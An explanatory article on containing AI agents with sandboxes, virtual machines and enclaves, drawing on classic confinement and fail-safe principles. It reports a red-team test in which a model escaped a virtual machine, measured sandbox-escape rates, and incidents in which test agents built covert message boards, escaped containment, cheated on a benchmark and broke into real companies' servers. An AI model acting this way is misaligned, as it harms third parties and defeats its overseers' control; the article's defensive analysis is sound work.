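# Isolating AI agents in trusted execution environments: fail-safe design and the limits of sandboxing

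## What a sandbox and an enclave each protect

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run code, change files and call online services on someone's behalf. Agents make mistakes, and an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or an email can turn an agent against its own user. Training reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them, so engineers also run agents inside a *sandbox*, which is any boundary, in software or hardware, that limits what a program can read, change or contact. The *outside state* is everything beyond that boundary that the agent could otherwise alter: files, accounts, databases, other machines and the inputs of other agents.

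Ideally, an agent can do anything inside the boundary, including take over the operating system it runs on, but can change nothing outside except by sending a request to a checkpoint it cannot tamper with. This checkpoint, the *supervisor*, is a program that compares each request with a policy and carries out the ones the policy allows. Nobody then has to settle whether the agent is honest, confused or hijacked before letting it work. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a containment design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, similarly treats the agent as potentially malicious and enforces the rules outside the model, because defences within the model offer no deterministic guarantee.

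The supervisor needs protection of its own, which a *trusted execution environment* (TEE) can provide. A TEE is a set of processor features that shield code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. An *enclave* is one protected instance inside a TEE, and it can be as small as a single process or as large as a whole virtual machine. Enclaves and sandboxes protect different things, so an enclave is not simply a stronger sandbox.

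### Four boundaries and what each relies on

A security boundary depends on its *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary's guarantee to hold. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains that a flaw anywhere in that base can undo the security of the entire system.

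The lightest boundary restricts a single process. Every request a program makes for files or network connections goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and features such as seccomp and Landlock on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS let the kernel deny some of those requests. The agent still shares the kernel with the user's own programs, so a single exploitable flaw in it can defeat the restrictions. Some processes may also run outside the sandbox. The AI company Anthropic includes this type of sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, to restrict the shell commands the agent runs. Anthropic tells users that other processes Claude Code starts, such as command hooks and local tool servers, run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

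A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the kernel of the *host*, the operating system and hypervisor of the physical machine. Some products reduce the kernel's exposure to the program with a layer such as gVisor, which handles many of the program's requests before they reach the kernel. Anthropic's chat service Claude.ai uses gVisor, according to the blogger Willison (2026).

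A virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To escape, it must still get past the *hypervisor*, which runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic's guide for Claude Code users, ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available. That separation depends on the hypervisor and on the virtual disks and network cards that the host supplies. These have failed in practice. Abdollahi and colleagues cite agents that exploited misconfigurations and bugs to escape both containers and virtual machines.

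An enclave relies on the processor to protect its memory. In the designs that ANSSI describes, the processor keeps this memory encrypted with a key that no software on the host can read. It decrypts data when the enclave's code uses them and encrypts the results before writing them back. Intel's SGX protects part of a process, while AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect an entire virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*. The trusted computing base shrinks to the processor, its firmware and the software running inside the enclave or virtual machine. In principle, this excludes the host's operating system and hypervisor, but ANSSI points out that cloud providers often put their own boot firmware into the customer's confidential virtual machine.

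The enclave comes last in this order and is the strongest, judged by how few things its own safety depends on. This measure does not cover the safety of anything around the enclave.

### The direction of protection

A sandbox protects the outside from the inside. Chip makers built TEEs to protect the inside from the host.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the standard industry account, defines a TEE by three properties: unauthorized parties cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code that runs there. These parties are other applications on the machine, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware. A typical customer is a hospital that wants to process patient records on a cloud company's servers without letting the company see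 them.

None of the three properties restricts what code in the enclave can do to outside systems. An agent in an enclave with an open network connection can delete the same remote files and send out the same data as an agent on a laptop with no isolation. The enclave also makes the agent harder for its operator to monitor, because the host can no longer read the agent's memory.

ANSSI groups protections by the attacker they defend against, and this grouping applies well to AI agents. Ordinary virtual machines should already give adequate isolation against a hostile *tenant*, someone who rents space on the same machine. If the attacker is a hostile *administrator*, confidential computing is the only hardware-based protection now available. A misbehaving agent is in the tenant's position. It runs on a machine that someone else controls, and the danger is what it might reach from there. An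 ordinary virtual machine with few ways out is therefore the main tool for containing it.

The TEE becomes useful if the agent breaks out of its virtual machine and takes over the host. The agent then controls any supervisor that runs as a normal program on that host, along with the supervisor's policy, passwords and log. If the supervisor runs in its own enclave, the enclave keeps the agent out, because TEEs were designed to protect programs from a hostile operating system. An outside party can also check that the enclave started with the right supervisor by asking the processor for *attestation*, which is signed evidence of the software loaded at the start.

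Containing an agent thus requires both a sandbox to protect the surrounding system from the agent and an enclave to protect the checkpoint from outside interference. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing adds depth to a defence but is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

### The confinement problem

The theory behind the checkpoint is about fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. He asked how the customer could stop the service from sending the program's owner data it was allowed to use. Stopping it from opening files it had no right to was already reasonably well understood. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence.

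Lampson's note lists several ways the service can leak information. It can write to a file in its owner's directory, send its owner a message, or encode a few bits in the bill for its work. It can also vary how heavily it computes, so that another program on the same machine can detect the message from changes in the system's speed. Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and *covert channels*, which nobody intended to carry information.

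Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close every path. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because even reading a disk or swapping memory involves a call on the supervisor. In the workable version, the customer trusts the supervisor, and any untrusted program that the confined program calls must also be confined. To control leaks through the bill and the covert channels, the supervisor makes the confined program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing it down or generating dummy disk traffic. This can be inefficient, and a customer who will tolerate some leakage can accept a limit on how much information escapes instead. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

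Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, since it could otherwise collect data during one call and leak it later. An agent that keeps notes between sessions violates this requirement.

### A wall, a door and a guard

Lampson was concerned with information getting out. An agent can also do damage by changing things, and the classic text on that problem is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published two years later, in 1975. They pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at the door. They observed that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. Two of these principles matter most for containing agents.

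*Complete mediation* means that the guard checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. A supervisor that inspects an agent's network requests but lets the agent write directly to a shared disk does not satisfy the principle.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the guard refuses a request unless a rule permits it. Today this is called an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations or operations, with everything else refused. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this default because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a needed service off an allowlist, the mechanism "tends to fail by refusing permission", and a frustrated user reports the problem quickly. A dangerous service left off a blocklist causes no visible failure,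 so the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

### What happens when a part breaks

Fail-safe defaults are one case of a broader property. A system is *fail-safe* if, when a part of it fails, it falls into a state that does no harm, usually by refusing the action. That is different from being secure. A door with a very strong magnetic lock is secure while the power is on, and in a power cut it swings open. (Fire engineers would call that door fail-safe, because the harm they fear is people trapped inside. One has to name the harm first. For an agent it is a change to the outside state that nobody approved.)

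If the supervisor crashes, the agent keeps running unmonitored when the supervisor only watches a copy of the agent's traffic, but is cut off when the supervisor is its only route out. Abdollahi and colleagues chose the second arrangement by giving the agent's virtual machine no usable disk or network card of its own. Claude Code's built-in sandbox fails open by default. If the sandbox cannot start because a software package is missing, Claude Code runs the agent's commands without it, unless the user has changed a setting to make the program exit instead. The default is understandable as a convenience for a developer on a laptop. Anthropic states this behaviour openly and recommends the stricter setting to organisations that rely on the sandbox as a security barrier.

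Anthropic also publishes a separate sandbox program that wraps the whole of Claude Code and fails safe when its policy is missing. With no settings file, it starts with the network blocked and writing confined to a few built-in folders. If the settings file is empty or invalid, it refuses to start. Anthropic warns users not to take a clean start as proof that their settings loaded. In Airlock, the file checker refuses any request from a user account that no policy names.

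Logs are harder, because writing them takes time. Airlock holds back each new encrypted web connection until an external ledger has stored a record of it, which adds about a quarter of a second per connection. If the ledger is unreachable, no new encrypted web connection opens. File accesses go ahead at once and their records follow in batches, every two seconds by default, so a failure can lose the last few seconds of file history. Unencrypted web requests and address lookups don't wait either. Airlock's stated reason for the split is that a connection can't be taken back once it has left the device. Whether an action can be undone seems the right test in general, though some file changes are hard to undo too.

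Saltzer and Schroeder compared using a log as an easier substitute for prevention to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet: a thief can still take the papers, but the owner can see the damage. They thought the idea worked badly in computers, since a clever intruder can repair the damage and alter the record of it. Keeping the log out of the agent's reach answers that objection, but it doesn't stop the agent from stealing data.

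Refusing an operation can also do harm. If a supervisor stops an agent halfway through moving records between two databases, both may end up wrong. Refusing when in doubt is harmless only if each permitted operation, on its own, leaves the outside world in an acceptable state. Enclaves don't help with this, because the Confidential Computing Consortium puts attacks on availability outside the scope of TEEs. Whoever runs the host can deny an enclave processor time or switch it off. This is mostly good for containment, provided that the agent stops whenever its supervisor does.

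### The guarantee as a conditional

The strongest promise that such a design can make has an "if" in it:

*If the trusted computing base holds, then the outside effects of a fully compromised agent lie within the permitted operations, plus whatever the recipients of those operations do in response.*

The claim is that, as long as the trusted computing base works, every outside effect the agent has is either something the permitted operations could do directly or something the recipients could do in reaction to them.

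Airlock's guarantee holds only if the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's entire virtual machine, including its kernel, can be trusted, and if the user has chosen a sensible policy. Under these assumptions, Abdollahi and colleagues allow the attacker full control of the agent, its tools and the kernel underneath them, with help from a malicious host. They exclude denial of service and the misuse of services that the policy permits. They also concede that some timing and covert channels remain, so the guarantee covers changes to the outside world but not every leak of information to a listener on the same machine.

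An invented example shows how much room is left. A clinic has an agent that writes monthly reports. The policy gives it one writable folder, read-only access to the appointments database, and two web services: the provider that runs the language model, and the staff messaging system. The agent turns hostile, and every part of the trusted computing base works perfectly. It can still do the following:

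- Delete or scramble every report in the folder, or fill the folder up. It can also change one figure in one report, which is probably worse, since nobody may notice.
- Leave a file in the folder that does harm later, when a member of staff opens it or a nightly program processes it outside the sandbox.
- Read every appointment record that its database account can see, and slow the database down with pointless queries.
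- Copy those records into requests to either web service. If an outsider can read what arrives there, the data are gone.
- Send staff a plausible message asking them to change a setting, pay an invoice or widen the agent's own permissions.

The agent cannot alter an appointment, contact a third service, rewrite the policy or erase the supervisor's log. If the supervisor holds the passwords and adds them to approved requests, the agent cannot steal them either, because they never enter the sandbox.

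The first and fourth items are the two that Anthropic warns about for every sandbox it offers. Anything the agent can read can leak through whatever network access remains, and the agent can damage any project folder it can write to. The second and last items belong to *R(P)*. They depend on the clinic's staff and its other software, and no processor feature affects them.

Lampson's cap on capacity does slow the copying. Say the database holds 8 megabytes and the messaging system is the only channel an outsider could read. With a limit of 4 kilobytes per message, copying out the whole database takes 200 minutes at ten messages a minute. At ten messages a day it takes 200 days, which gives someone a fair chance to notice. But the hundred most sensitive records, at 200 bytes each, would still fit in the first day's messages.

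### Why layers rarely multiply

When protection depends on a condition that may not hold, the obvious response is to add another boundary. Suppose that over a year a hostile agent has a 1% chance of getting through one fairly ordinary boundary and a 2% chance of getting through a second. If the two failures are independent, the chance that it gets through both is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

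If a single cause also has a 0.5% chance of opening both layers at once, the total chance of failure becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0002, or about 0.52%, which is 26 times as high. If failures were independent, a third layer with a 1% failure rate would cut the chance from 0.02% to 0.0002%. But if the shared cause opens that layer too, adding it only cuts the total from 0.52% to 0.50%. Spending money on more layers with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, because the total can't fall below 0.5%.

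Safeguards often share a cause of failure. A container and a set of process restrictions on the same machine depend on the same kernel, and two enclaves on the same chip depend on the same processor firmware. A typing error in a policy file affects both filters that read it. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues for moving protection down into hardware because security is "only as strong as the layers below it". The same rule means that if the hardware fails, every layer that depends on it fails too. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least common mechanism* is to minimize the machinery that everyone shares and depends on. Their principle of *separation of privilege* requires two keys held by different people, as with a bank vault, so that no single accident or betrayal opens the lock.

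With agents, failures of the layers are also linked because the same attacker faces each layer, even when the layers share no component. Suppose that only one agent in ten is good at breaking out, and that these agents get through the first layer 10% of the time and the second 20% of the time, while the rest never succeed. Averaged over all agents, the layers still fail 1% and 2% of the time, as before. But the chance that an agent gets through both is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, ten times the 0.02% obtained by multiplying the two averages.

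All these percentages are made up, and real ones are hard to obtain. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that defeating a protection mechanism often means waiting for a hardware fault or searching for a programming error, and that it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long the search will take. An estimate based on human attackers may also be a poor guide to a model that can search faster and more persistently.

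## A standard virtual machine tested against a cyber-capable model

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), a test of how well an ordinary virtual machine can contain a model that is good at hacking. GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, was asked to break out of the kind of virtual machine that Dinaburg normally uses as a sandbox. By Dinaburg's count, the model escaped three times, each time past better-patched software.

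Dinaburg ran the virtual machine on his own Linux development computer using QEMU and KVM, which are open-source and widely used together. KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines on the processor, and QEMU is an ordinary program that imitates the rest of a computer for them. Dinaburg told the agent that it was playing capture-the-flag, a hacking exercise in which the player wins by reading a protected file, and that it had to escape the virtual machine to win. The agent could do anything inside the virtual machine. Dinaburg got the idea for the challenge from a recent security incident in one of OpenAI's model evaluations, which involved the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

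The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, because Dinaburg expected escape attempts to crash the virtual machine and didn't want each crash to stop the agent too. This setup made cheating possible, but Dinaburg accepted the risk because the computer held nothing important and a person could check any finished exploit for shortcuts. The agent then worked alone for hours, reading source code and research papers and dropping approaches that failed. Dinaburg writes, "My main job was to physically reboot the machine", but also decided what to patch between rounds.

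### Three rounds of patching

About an hour into the first round, the whole host froze. The agent had found that the host's kernel had a flaw made public a few weeks earlier. Nobody had published a working exploit, so the agent wrote its own, which locked up the computer instead of giving the agent control. Dinaburg counts this as an escape and has no doubt that a little more revision would have produced a clean one. That's probably right, but in the first round the agent only crashed its host and did not read the file.

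Dinaburg then installed the newest kernel available for Debian 12, an older release of a Linux distribution that still receives security updates. This time the agent escaped by combining two flaws in a library that provides virtual machines with networking. One was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but Debian 12 still shipped the affected version. The library's developers had already fixed the other, but nobody had labelled it a security problem. A Debian 12 system with every update installed would therefore still have had both flaws.

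For the last round, Dinaburg built QEMU and the networking library from their developers' latest source code and left out every QEMU feature the virtual machine didn't need. The agent worked for roughly twelve hours and tried several approaches that failed. It found a flawed service on the host that it could reach over the network, but a kernel restriction on that service stopped it. It eventually combined four flaws, three of them previously unknown. Kernel developers had already fixed the fourth, but the fix had not reached Debian's kernel because nobody had recognised it as a security fix.

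Patching made the agent's job harder, since the first crash took an hour and the last escape took most of a day. But a patch protects a computer only after someone has found the flaw, recognised that it matters for security, fixed it, shipped the fix and installed it. In each round, a different one of these steps had failed. Owners control only installation, so even the strictest update policy could not have fixed the new flaws in the final round.

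Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume a plain virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent, and advises treating such agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the security term for a patient, well-resourced intruder. Dinaburg's reason, which Schneier (2026) quotes with approval in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, is that "there is simply too much attack surface."

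### Why the target is so large

A general-purpose virtual machine runs an unmodified operating system, which is built for a real computer with disks, a network card, a screen, a keyboard, timers and start-up firmware. QEMU therefore imitates all of these in software. Each imitation is code on the host that accepts whatever the virtual machine sends it. An agent that controls the virtual machine's kernel can send data that no normal driver would send, and a mistake in how the host handles that data can give the agent some access to the host.

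KVM adds a more direct risk because it is part of the host's kernel, so a flaw in it exposes the most privileged software on the computer to attack. A virtual machine has less contact with that kernel than a container does, but it still has some.

People who run an agent want conveniences such as seeing its screen, moving files in and out and giving it some network access, and each of these needs more shared code. Dinaburg, a professional security researcher, singles out the display as an innocuous feature that adds something to exploit. Dinaburg also didn't know what the networking library was until the agent found a way through it, even though the library was in the trusted computing base of Dinaburg's own sandbox. Most users surely know less about what their sandboxes contain. Removing unneeded features helps, but Dinaburg had done some of that before the final round.

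### What one test can support

The title of Dinaburg's article is broader than its evidence supports. One tester used one computer, which ran an older Linux release with the kernel's protections against certain processor flaws switched off. The agent noticed the missing protections and tried to take advantage of this, but the results were too unreliable. Dinaburg did not test the slimmer virtual machine software that cloud companies often use, which has far fewer imitated devices. Each configuration was run only once, so the results show that the agent can succeed but not how often.

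Starting on the host may also have helped the agent. From inside the virtual machine, it might have found it harder to learn which software the host ran, and a crash would have ended its work. Anyone watching the server would also have noticed if it froze.

Outside testers found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could not find new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with current patches, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card (the developer's published account of its tests). This result and the previous one involve different models and different sandboxes, so they don't show a trend. But together they are evidence against dismissing every virtual machine as useless, and against relying on an earlier model's failure to escape.

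The main consequence for containment design is that it should now plan for an agent taking over the host, which is the scenario that justifies putting the supervisor in its own enclave. Even with the enclave, an agent that controls the host can use the host's files and network connections, so the enclave helps only with what the supervisor alone controls.

### Ability and inclination

Dinaburg's agent broke out because it was instructed to. Anthropic also tested how often its models leave a sandbox when nobody has asked them to, and published the figures in November 2026 with the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as the generally available Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards for vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios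 in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

Weakening the sandbox makes this a test of inclination, because a model that stays inside when the way out is easy probably doesn't lack the skill to leave. The figures therefore don't measure how strong a proper sandbox is. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that escapes fell while ability rose, so the fall is not a sign of a less dangerous intruder. Pogorelec reports that in an Anthropic benchmark of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

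The rate fell sharply, from 39% to about 3%, and the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to matter in practice. But 3% is still high for an agent that works all day. If each scenario were independent, a model with a 3.1% rate would have a 96% chance of overstepping at least once in a hundred scenarios (1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96). Ordinary work presumably involves fewer temptations than a test designed around them, so the real rate per task should be lower, though nobody seems to know by how much.

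A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's separate behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, the 3.1% could be too low by an unknown amount. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that a model's inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

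Tests by outsiders suggest that the inclination to overstep limits is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The testers had left internet access on, so the model overstepped its instructions without breaking a barrier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, however, reports that an outside partner saw that model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rates this incident as low severity.

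Even a perfect measurement of an agent's inclination to escape would cover only agents acting on their own initiative. An attacker who hijacks an agent can give it a motive, much as Dinaburg did.

### A smaller boundary

One response to Dinaburg's result is to give the agent less to attack. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor built only to contain a dangerous AI model. Some processor cores run only the model and others run only the hypervisor. No wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so this separation doesn't depend on software setting permissions correctly. The two sets of cores also have separate caches, which removes many of the covert channels that arise when programs share a processor.

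To use a disk, a network or a graphics chip, the model writes a request into a single shared area of memory. The hypervisor checks the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device itself. The hypervisor doesn't imitate devices, which the model could otherwise probe, or divide a processor among competing virtual machines, so its code can be short. The model could still attack through the shared memory, because the hypervisor has to interpret whatever the model writes there. Airlock, which also denies the agent devices of its own, works with existing processors.

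Guillotine is also fail-safe. The hypervisor and a separate control console exchange regular signals, and the system cuts the power and physically disconnects the cables if either side stops receiving the other's signals or if an internal check in the hypervisor fails. Mickens and colleagues describe two more drastic levels above this "offline" one. In the first, the operators damage the cables so that someone must replace them, and in the second they destroy the hardware by fire, flooding or other means.

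Seven administrators control these levels. Loosening the isolation takes five votes and tightening it takes three, so a model that had persuaded four administrators could neither loosen its own restrictions nor stop the other three from tightening them. However, three mistaken or malicious administrators can also shut the system down, which could be serious if a hospital depends on it.

Mickens and colleagues report no prototype of Guillotine, and the design needs new chips. It also leaves the hardest judgement to a "misbehavior detector" that they treat as a black box, even though it is part of the trusted computing base. Guillotine confines the model's own computation and forbids new executable code on the model's cores, to prevent the model from rewriting itself. This is a problem for agents in particular. Dinaburg's virtual machine was a place for an agent to build and run software, which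 requires constantly creating new executable code. An agent under Guillotine would have to do this work on another machine, which would need its own sandbox.

### A proved boundary

Mickens and colleagues also want someone to prove their hypervisor correct. In *formal verification*, people or programs write a mathematical proof that code has a stated property, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Unlike testing, which samples some inputs, a proof can cover all of them. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving that flaws are absent rather than racing to patch them. Galois has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells formal methods, but Dinaburg's three rounds do illustrate it.

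Until recently, proving an isolation boundary correct took so much work that it was practical only for very small systems. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that can also serve as a hypervisor. It has 8,700 lines of C code, and verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025). At that rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, and QEMU and the Linux kernel together are well over that size.

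Kleppmann expects AI to change this, because writing proofs suits language models unusually well. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so mistakes do little harm. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

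Comparing the count with seL4 would be misleading, because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof, which Klein and colleagues published in 2009, shows that the kernel's C code always follows its specification. It assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly, and it did not cover timing leaks. A virtual machine on seL4 still needs a program to emulate its devices, and the proof doesn't cover that program, although seL4 can confine it.

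The library proofs can be much narrower. One of Anthropic's examples proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, wrong answers that cause no memory error, or the rest of any product that uses the library. Still, a proof of this type for Dinaburg's networking library would have been worth having if its limits had matched how QEMU uses the library.

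As proofs become easier to produce, Kleppmann expects the hard part to be specifying which properties matter. For a sandbox, it is fairly easy to specify that the agent cannot write to the host's memory, but much harder to specify that it cannot pass information to another program on the same computer. A useful proof of the second property would need an accurate model of the processor's timing, and chip makers do not publish most of the details.

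## Laboratory agents that reached the internet from isolated tests

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had left their sandboxes without being told to and had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a security test and looking for the answers. They reached the internet through a service OpenAI had given them for installing software. The incident gave Dinaburg the idea of telling a model to escape from its sandbox.

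The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together with a technical report it released the same day. OpenAI is describing its own failure, but the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation of the break-in.

### One permitted service

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, inside a research environment that served many training runs and tests at once. Many of these containers had no internet access, but the agents still needed to install software. OpenAI therefore let them use its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial program that stores software packages and supplies them on request. Artifactory could download packages from the internet, so no container had to connect to the internet itself. Many of the agents used the same login.

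The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products and let some agents reason for far longer than customers can. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

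### From a note to a break-in

The problem began during training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May 2026, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, agents in other containers found such notes and began to leave their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the shared login let them write files as well as read them.

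On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make it send requests to the internet on their behalf. Agents later shared the method on the board. On 26 June they gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and by 4 July they were using it so heavily that it stopped working.

OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, started a rebuilt copy on 6 July and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt copy started. That afternoon they restarted the message board, this time putting messages in folder names.

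On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

Once outside, agents reasoned that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks. On 10 July, one found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed logins with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories, some internal data, and logins to the company's messaging system. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

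Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. Those tasks make up 22% of the test, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up. Agents mostly turned to each other when they were stuck. The break-in didn't improve their scores. Most of them had already obtained their answers by cheating, but some had read online that the grader also checked how an agent got its answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. An estimate of the risk based on what the agents stood to gain would have been far too low.

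### Why nobody stopped it earlier

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert that led OpenAI to act. OpenAI had three earlier warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage. |
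| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of Artifactory. | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests two days later. |
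| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's permissions. | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |

The 27 June warning is the most telling because it gave responders the essential facts two weeks before the break-in. Better detection would not have been enough, since they had no rule requiring them to stop a test when they learned such facts. On 5 July the team treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server.

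An attack on OpenAI's own research cluster triggered the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI mentions no alert from the traffic to Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. On the last day, in the hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents broke out of a container onto its host and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

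### What the package service connected

OpenAI had put the agents in separate containers but given them all write access to the same service. If a hundred sandboxed agents share a writable service, 4,950 pairs of them can exchange messages through it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism addresses this danger. Agents need only read access to install packages, so the service could have rejected all their writes.

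Shared storage also connects agents that run at different times. On 19 July, agents from a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to become administrators again. Training also connected earlier agents to later ones. The agents that restarted the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the old route to the internet were open. Wiping the server erased the messages but not what the model had learned from that period. Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep no memory between calls therefore also applies to the model's weights if training continues while the sandbox is leaking.

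The incident also shows that a proxy with internet access is part of the boundary. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls refused the agent's direct connection, but this did not keep the agent off the internet, because Artifactory had its own connection and could be induced to use it for others. OpenAI was relying on a large program for managing software packages as a guard, which put that whole program in the trusted computing base. Enclaves around the agents would not by themselves have closed this route, since the agents were allowed to use Artifactory.

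When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, most of the earlier exposure returned. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the path that agents had used to become administrators and restricted the types of request they could send. These measures had some effect, and three early attempts to get out failed. But the new copy still let agents create folders without logging in and could still contact the internet, so agents only had to find another flaw to regain the access they had in June. The cryptographer Green (2026) adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI rebuilt the server without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to get from a container to its host.

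### Connected by mistake

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

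All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. In each one, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, in four separate runs. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
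- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
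- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

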